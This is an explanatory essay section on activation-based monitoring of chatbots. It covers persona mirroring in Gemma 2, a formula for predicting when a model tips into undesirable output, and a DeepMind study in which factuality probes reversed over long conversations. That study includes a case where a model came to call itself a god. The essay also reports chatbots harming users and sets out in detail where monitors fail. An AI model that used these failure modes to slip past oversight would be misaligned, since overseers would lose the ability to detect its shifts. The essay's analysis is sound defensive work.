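*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, used a monitor of this kind to detect the mirroring described earlier, in which Gemma 2 27B took on the styles of simulated users. The researchers took vectors for many personality traits and found the few directions along which these vectors varied most, such as one from agreeable to antagonistic. The shift along these directions was statistically significant in 54% to 94% of conversation topics, depending on the pair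 of styles. Text features and a separate judge model supported the finding that the replies also changed.

A threshold halfway between the two styles would misclassify about 4.5% of conversations at the low end of the 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviation range mentioned earlier, and less than 0.1% at the high end. This holds only if the readings for each style form a bell curve and those differences describe individual conversations. A monitor would do worse in practice, because real users are rarely so consistently ironic or diplomatic.

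The subject of the conversation is a bigger problem. With neutral users, the topic category accounted for 53% to 64% of the variation in the readings. Creative writing and politics, for example, were at opposite ends of the agreeable–antagonistic direction. With a single threshold for all conversations, a change of subject would therefore often trigger the monitor. Subtracting each topic's average would leave 36% to 47% of the variance, reducing the standard deviation to 0.60 to 0.69 times its original size. A persona shift of a given size would then be about one and a half times as large relative to the standard deviation. The monitor would still have to distinguish harmful mirroring from harmless mirroring, such as answering an ironic user ironically.

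### Forecasting a tipping point

A more ambitious monitor would warn of a change before it happens. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for this. The journal *Patterns* published it on October 8, 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

The formula treats a reply as a competition between a desirable answer and an undesirable one. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", the researchers average the activations for six phrases like "The Earth is round" to get a vector *B*, and for six phrases like "The Earth is flat" to get a vector *D*. The vector *A* represents the prompt. They simplify the network to a single attention operation, in which the weight on earlier content grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest content. Leaving out a scaling constant, after *n*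 pieces of desirable content the model's state is proportional to

e^(A·B)·A + n·e^(B·B)·B

The undesirable answer comes next when this state has a larger dot product with *D* than with *B*. Solving for *n* gives the tipping point:

n* = [(A·B − A·D)·e^(A·B)] / [(B·D − B·B)·e^(B·B)]

The result is rounded up. If the prompt is closer to *D* than to *B*, the numerator is negative and the model gives the undesirable answer immediately. If it is closer to *B*, the outcome depends on the denominator. The model never switches to undesirable content when B·B is larger than B·D, because desirable content reinforces itself, but when B·D is larger, each desirable sentence brings the model closer to an undesirable one.

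That last condition means the formula can predict a delayed tip only when *D* is longer than *B*, because B·D cannot exceed B·B if the two vectors have the same length. Such a forecast therefore depends on the length of an average over six phrases. Networks also rescale their activations before attention, which should reduce differences in length. The researchers checked this by simulating a fuller network layer with random weights 50 times. The tip came after 5.1 steps on average instead of 4, but random weights can't show how a trained network behaves.

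*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes the first test, which used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and three prompts, about the shape of the Earth, the danger of vaccines and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the undesirable answer would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, while always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. The procedure makes its prediction after the model has generated one token, and predicts an immediate shift if that token already leans towards the undesirable answer. For immediate shifts, this is closer to early detection than to forecasting.

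A later paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21, or 18 of 19 without two borderline cases. All seven models, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, are old and were not trained as assistants. The test covered single replies, so it doesn't show that the formula can forecast a change across a conversation. The formula also has trouble with negation, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the false statement "The Earth is flat".

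The researchers studied long conversations using a Stanford collection of 207,443 chatbot turns from 3,278 conversations with 19 people whom chatbots had harmed. The share of undesirable content so far was the strongest predictor of whether the next turn would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before that turn had an odds ratio of 2.7, while conversation length made almost no difference, at 1.04. This suggests that an alarm based on length alone would work poorly. The result fits OpenAI's statement if long conversations are risky because of the content that accumulates in them.

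However, this analysis relates labels on earlier turns to the label on the next and doesn't use the activations that the formula needs, so any theory in which behaviour carries over would predict the same result. The analysis also doesn't seem to rule out persistence of topic as the explanation, although Johnson and Huo argue that it does. If a user returned to the same delusion throughout a conversation, earlier undesirable replies would also predict later ones. With only 19 users, a few could account for much of the pattern.

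### When the direction changes its meaning

Designers of monitors that read activations usually find a direction in advance, on short texts, and assume that it means the same thing a hundred turns later. The formula relies on this assumption for D − B. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the assumption for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* and found that it did not hold.

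They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question followed by each possible answer. They recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. For each question *qᵢ*, let *aᵢ⁺* be the factual answer, *aᵢ⁻* the false one, and φ the probe's score, which is higher for answers that look factual. The margin is

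margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

The margin is positive when the probe scores factual answers higher than false ones overall, and negative when it scores them lower. For example, if a factual answer scores 3 and the false one scores −3, that question adds 6. If a conversation changes the scores to −2 and 2, the question adds −4, and a probe with a threshold of zero labels the false answer as factual.

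The first version of the probe was easy to reverse. After a short exchange in which the user declares it "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly, the probe's margin became negative on new questions. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way. Perhaps these probes had learned to detect the answer expected from the model, which is normally also the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that still tracked the facts when the model's behaviour was inverted.

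They then replayed two conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Even with the improved probe, the margin for questions about the topic became negative in both conversations, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

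| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

In this conversation, a fixed probe would label the model's false claims about chakras as factual and, if the model corrected itself, would label the correction as false. Asking whether sound travels through a vacuum wouldn't reveal this error, because the probe would classify that answer correctly. Training the probe on opposite day probably didn't prevent the error because opposite day inverts every answer, whereas the chakras conversation inverts only some.

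The reversal occurred even though Gemma had written neither conversation, and it was much the same when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma directly. How the text presented the model mattered more than who wrote it. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, but still much less than after the conversations. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.

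This suggests that the direction depends on the role the model is playing, and that the reversal doesn't mean the model has lost its knowledge. The emotion study described earlier also found that representations depend on who is speaking. But the change didn't always disappear at once. The researchers extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras rose substantially but stayed below zero.

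The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change, so the problem may be worse in larger models. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, at the first layers where the probe could detect factuality, and continued through the later layers, so probing a different layer wouldn't avoid it. A method that finds the direction without labelled answers did no better, and after a long conversation it often failed even on general questions.

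The study tested few conversations, and Qwen3 14B, the only model from another family, lacked the knowledge of the topics needed for any test except opposite day. Because the researchers read the activations after the answer, they couldn't show that the direction causes the model to answer as it does. They also didn't test persona directions, which may be more stable. A direction that works in short conversations may not work in long ones, so anyone who builds a monitor on a persona direction has to check it in long conversations.

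### False alarms over a hundred turns

Even a probe that keeps its meaning will make mistakes, and a long conversation gives it many chances. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a monitor wrongly signals a change of mode on 1% of turns. Over 100 turns, it gives one false signal on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Requiring several signals in a row reduces this greatly, but only if the errors are independent. They often won't be, since a subject that causes an error on one turn is likely to cause another on the next. The last column assumes the same 1% error rate, but with a 50% chance that a false signal on one turn is followed by another on the next.

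| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm within 100 turns, independent errors | False alarm within 100 turns, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal | 63% | 40% |
| Two signals in a row | 1% | 22% |
| Three signals in a row | 0.01% | 12% |

Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how rare the problem is. An article from Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the same share of 100,000 long conversations, or 70, involve a dangerous mode, and the monitor catches all of them. If the monitor's errors are independent, raising an alarm after any signal would produce about 63,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 900 would be real. Requiring three signals in a row would leave only about 10 false alarms. If the errors cluster, requiring three in a row would still produce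 nearly 12,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 170 would be real.

A stricter rule also takes longer to respond. A monitor that detects a real mode on 80% of turns needs 1.25 turns on average to give one signal and almost five to give three in a row. A rule that requires three in a row would miss a mode that lasted only two turns, and it might never respond to one that came and went, as in the argument about consciousness. Counting signals over a longer window would handle that case better, although clustered errors would still inflate the count.

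### What a sound monitor needs

Designers therefore have to measure the error rate, and how errors cluster, on long conversations, because setting a threshold on single questions measures neither. The test set should include long conversations that are intense but harmless, such as those in which a user grieves for a parent or writes a villain's monologue, because these are the most likely to cause runs of false signals. Designers should also put all of a user's conversations in either the data for setting the threshold or the data for testing it. Otherwise the monitor may appear to work because it has learned to recognise particular users.

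To find out whether a direction has reversed, the software could copy the conversation at intervals and ask the copy questions with known answers, hidden from the user. Some questions should be general and some should concern the current topic. If the margin falls only on the topical questions, the model has probably taken on a role related to the topic, and the probe's readings on that topic are no longer reliable. If it falls on both kinds, something broader has changed. Some questions should also be about the model, because accuracy on identity questions dropped after the chakras conversation. The DeepMind researchers warn that asking a question may change the role the model is playing, so this check is imperfect too, but unlike a fixed probe, it can show that something has gone wrong.

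The monitor also needs a record of everything the model received. The agent called Paul stopped identifying as Paul because its software had dropped the persona prompt, which nobody could have learned from the visible messages. Summaries of earlier conversations, including OpenAI's safety summaries, can also change a reply without appearing in the chat. Without the full input, an investigator can't replay the conversation with one part removed to find what caused the change. Keeping that input reduces privacy, especially in the conversations that most need monitoring, but a provider that deletes sensitive notes after a short time may also delete the evidence needed to explain a later failure.
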